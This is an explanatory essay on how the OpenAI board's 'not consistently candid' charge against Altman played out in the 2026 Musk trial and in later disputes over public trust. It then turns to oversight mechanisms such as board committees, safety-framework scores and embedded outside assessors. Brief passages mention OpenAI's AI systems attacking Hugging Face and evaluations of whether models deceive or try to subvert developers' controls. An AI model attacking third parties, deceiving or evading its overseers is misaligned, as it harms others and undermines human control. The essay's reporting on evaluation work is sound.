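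Sutskever appeared in person on 11 May and confirmed what he had written about lying. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he collected evidence for the board for about a year. His deposition suggests instead that he thought about Altman's removal for a year or more, then wrote a memo when the directors asked for one. He said he later signed the letter supporting Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed, which explains why he switched sides without implying that he had come to see Altman as honest.

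Altman took the stand the next day. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, opened his cross-examination with "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman said he believed so. Asked whether he always told the truth, he said he typically did, though he had told the occasional lie, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). Most people would have to say the same, so the answer proves little. Molo then asked whether he told people things because they wanted to hear them, "whether they're true or not", and kept returning to the board's words, "consistently candid". Altman replied that he doubted those words were the full reason for his firing, and added that the directors had asked him to come back the next morning.

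Molo also said that four witnesses, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, had all testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Altman said he wasn't aware of their testimony but disagreed with it. He would not concede that the old board had fired him for lying, and attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court. As Molo kept naming people he believed Altman had lied to, the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, reminded the jury that "lawyers' questions are not evidence".

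On 18 May the jury found for Altman and OpenAI because Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations. The jurors therefore did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity, or whether Altman had been candid with his directors in 2023.

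## What the phrase came to mean for trust in AI companies

The verdict did not settle whether Altman was candid, and people still quote the board's phrase to make different points. Some are arguing about Altman himself, and others about whether any board could have controlled him.

### Four lessons from the firing

The simplest lesson is that the directors meant what they said and were right to act. If Altman withheld what they needed to know, the charity's control of the company was only formal. The directors also couldn't rely on a promise to do better, because they would have had to take his word for that too. Toner and McCauley have defended the firing on roughly these grounds, and stood by it in an article for The Economist in May 2024.

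Marcus reached the same view within weeks of the firing, when there was far less evidence, from what Altman conceded to get his job back. Altman gave up his board seat, accepted that Brockman would lose his, and agreed to an investigation, while D'Angelo stayed on the board after voting to fire him. Marcus doubted that Altman would have agreed to all this if the directors had no legitimate complaint. This is weak evidence, because both sides were trying to save the company and an innocent man can also accept an investigation. The memos and sworn testimony that came out later are much stronger evidence for the charge.

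But even if the charge was true, it wouldn't show that the directors had to fire Altman. They could have told other executives to report to them directly, or hired their own staff to check what they heard. WilmerHale didn't think his conduct required dismissal. It is unclear whether gentler measures would have worked, since a formal reporting line might not have reassured employees who feared that Altman would find out.

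Other people accept that the directors may have had a case but blame them for losing. The board could remove Altman by a vote, but to keep him out it needed the staff to keep working and the investors to keep paying. Those people knew Altman, and the board gave them nothing specific to weigh against his side of the story. Without specifics from the board, people speculated. Marcus recalls a popular theory on X that D'Angelo had acted out of a conflict of interest, though Altman later defended D'Angelo. The commentator Mike Solana's theory, as Marcus paraphrases it, was that Toner was a communist.

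The directors' silence about their reasons looks like a mistake. Perhaps no explanation would have moved employees who were about to sell shares, and Altman still runs the company even though many details have since come out. But by the time Toner gave her examples, the staff had already picked a side and a new board had declared its confidence in him. A better excuse for the directors is that much of their evidence came from Murati, whom they had just put in charge, and publishing it might have exposed her. Even so, they could have mentioned the startup fund, since a director had reportedly discovered that problem by chance.

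According to Marcus, the technology journalist Kara Swisher described the firing as a palace coup over a mere difference of opinion. He was arguing with her at the time, but he admits that she "even had me going" for a while. On this view, the phrase was a pretext, because a board with a real case would have stated it, and these directors had other reasons to want Altman gone, such as his attempt to remove Toner and his reported quarrel with Sutskever over commercialization. Sutskever's admission that he had waited for a board less friendly to Altman lends this some support.

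The board's complaint about Altman's candor seems to have been more than a pretext. Sutskever also accused Altman of lying in a memo he sent only to the three outside directors, before anyone needed a public explanation, and people don't usually bother with a pretext in private. WilmerHale, working for a board that had taken Altman back, also accepted that the directors had given their real reasons. The fight over Toner's seat could have been both a power struggle and a candor problem if Altman misrepresented McCauley's views to win it.

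One can also blame OpenAI's structure without judging Altman's honesty. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but the staff could leave, Microsoft could hire them, and the investors' stakes would be worth little without them. Together, the staff, Microsoft and the investors could make the directors reverse the dismissal. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published in June 2024, described the five days as a choice between OpenAI's original plan of cautious development and something close to an ordinary venture-backed startup. Most employees preferred the startup, where their equity would be worth millions.

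Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, finds a "catastrophic mismatch between leverage and interest" among those who could govern AI. He is writing about governments and technology companies, but OpenAI's directors had much the same problem. Their job was to protect the public's interest, but they had less leverage than the people they oversaw.

Sutskever's change of sides is the best evidence for this view. He believed the charge but, to save the company, still signed the letter calling for Altman's return. But blaming the structure can excuse the directors' own mistakes. They fired Altman without warning during a share sale and gave no reasons, and a better-prepared board might have held out. It is also not obviously bad that employees can overrule directors, since directors can be wrong or hasty.

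### From the boardroom to the public

The directors' charge was about what Altman told them, but within six months people were applying it to what OpenAI told everyone else, mostly because of three disputes that came to a head in May 2024.

The most serious case involved employees who left OpenAI. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had for years threatened to take back shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to disparage the company or reveal that the agreement existed. The terms became public after Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign.

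Altman said he hadn't known about the threat, but he had signed incorporation papers that let the company take shares back. His signature doesn't prove that he read the clause or remembered it, but it makes his ignorance harder to excuse. OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February and started updating its documents in April, but Piper found the old language in a document from 29 April that Lightcap had signed. In a memo to former employees, which CNBC saw, the company wrote that it had not canceled anyone's vested shares and would not do so. It also promised to release them from the non-disparagement terms, unless those terms bound both sides. The memo didn't mention another threat that Piper had reported, to exclude people from the company-run sales that are the main way to turn such shares into money.

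These agreements were worse for trust than an ordinary broken promise because they distorted the evidence about the company. Many former employees stood to lose a great deal of money by speaking, but an outsider might have taken their silence as a mildly good sign. The same pressure may have kept former employees from backing up the directors' account in November 2023.

The second dispute was about Sky, a voice OpenAI had released with its new model GPT-4o. It reminded many listeners of the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI in the film *Her*. Altman had twice asked Johansson to lend her voice to ChatGPT, and he posted the word "her" on X. OpenAI took the voice down but maintained that the resemblance was a coincidence. It probably never told the actress behind Sky to imitate anyone. But a company that auditions hundreds of people can choose a voice that sounds like Johansson's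 without asking anyone to imitate her, so the denial could be accurate and still leave out what people wanted to know.

OpenAI had also promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by 2023 to its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Just after the team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, Fortune reported that the team had never received it. OpenAI might have argued that the promise covered several years and that most of the computing power was due in the later years, but by the end of May it had offered no explanation.

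After Piper published the documents, one critic, Keller Scholl, wrote that OpenAI's denials were what one would expect from "a company that is not consistently candid". Zeff connected the phrase to the public's trust in OpenAI at about the same time. This accusation differs from the board's because a chief executive owes his directors information that a company doesn't generally owe the public. The missing computing power is a broken promise rather than a lack of candor, unless OpenAI knew from the start that it wouldn't deliver. None of the three disputes is evidence of what Altman told the board in 2023. The comparison still works because the public, like the directors, depends on the company for information about things it can't see.

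OpenAI was also increasingly asking people to rely on its word. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website. Forms of "safe" and "safety" appeared 64 times in 2022, 384 times in 2023 and 687 times in 2024, while "trustworthy" went from 3 to 51 over the same period. These are raw counts, so part of the rise may be because OpenAI published more, and they can't show whether the company meant what it wrote.

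In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published a letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. An OpenAI spokeswoman answered that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", and OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline for staff. Platformer found the accusations thin. In a New York Times article about the letter, Kokotajlo made one specific complaint, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. The signatories may have given so little detail because of the agreements, or because they had little to tell.

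By the time of Musk's lawsuit, the doubts extended well beyond Altman. Altman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children, which gave little reason to think Musk would be a safer guardian. Musk's lawyers pointed to OpenAI's dealings with companies Altman had a stake in, such as the chip startup Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* concluded that neither side had offered "a clean, reassuring story about AI governance", and that any AI leader would find it hard to claim the moral high ground.

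### Checks on what companies tell

If directors and the public can't rely on anyone's word alone, they need other sources of information. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that, according to the company's safety framework, can require reports and information from management. The board can also reverse management's decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave OpenAI 90% for oversight by a board committee, the joint highest score.

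A right to demand information is useful only to directors who know what to ask for. The director of the hypothetical pump company could have demanded any test report, but had never heard of the thirteenth test. Directors tend to learn about such things from auditors or from employees who speak up. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 0% for internal audit. They gave it 25% for encouraging staff to speak up, because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy but doesn't promise to protect people from retaliation. None of the twelve companies committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference. The scores measure what companies put in writing, and what the companies do in practice may be better or worse.

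OpenAI has since let some outsiders in. In September 2026, after its AI systems had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles included time for the company to fix problems before publication. On 16 November OpenAI named the first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce test AI models, and Goodfire studies how models work internally.

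The terms for outside evaluators at OpenAI vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months at the company investigating whether its models try to subvert their developers' controls. The team may publicly explain the limits of its work. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception.

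Critics replied that this was much less than Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

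Mowshowitz welcomed the program but thought it still broke Altman's pledge, which seems fair. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Visits of six weeks or four months fall short of that. The assessors are also there to examine models and safeguards, so they might discover a failed safety test that management hadn't mentioned to the directors, but they wouldn't normally come across an undisclosed investment fund.

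In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves". The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each also aims to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. But the pledges set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so the committees may meet before the auditors have anything to report.
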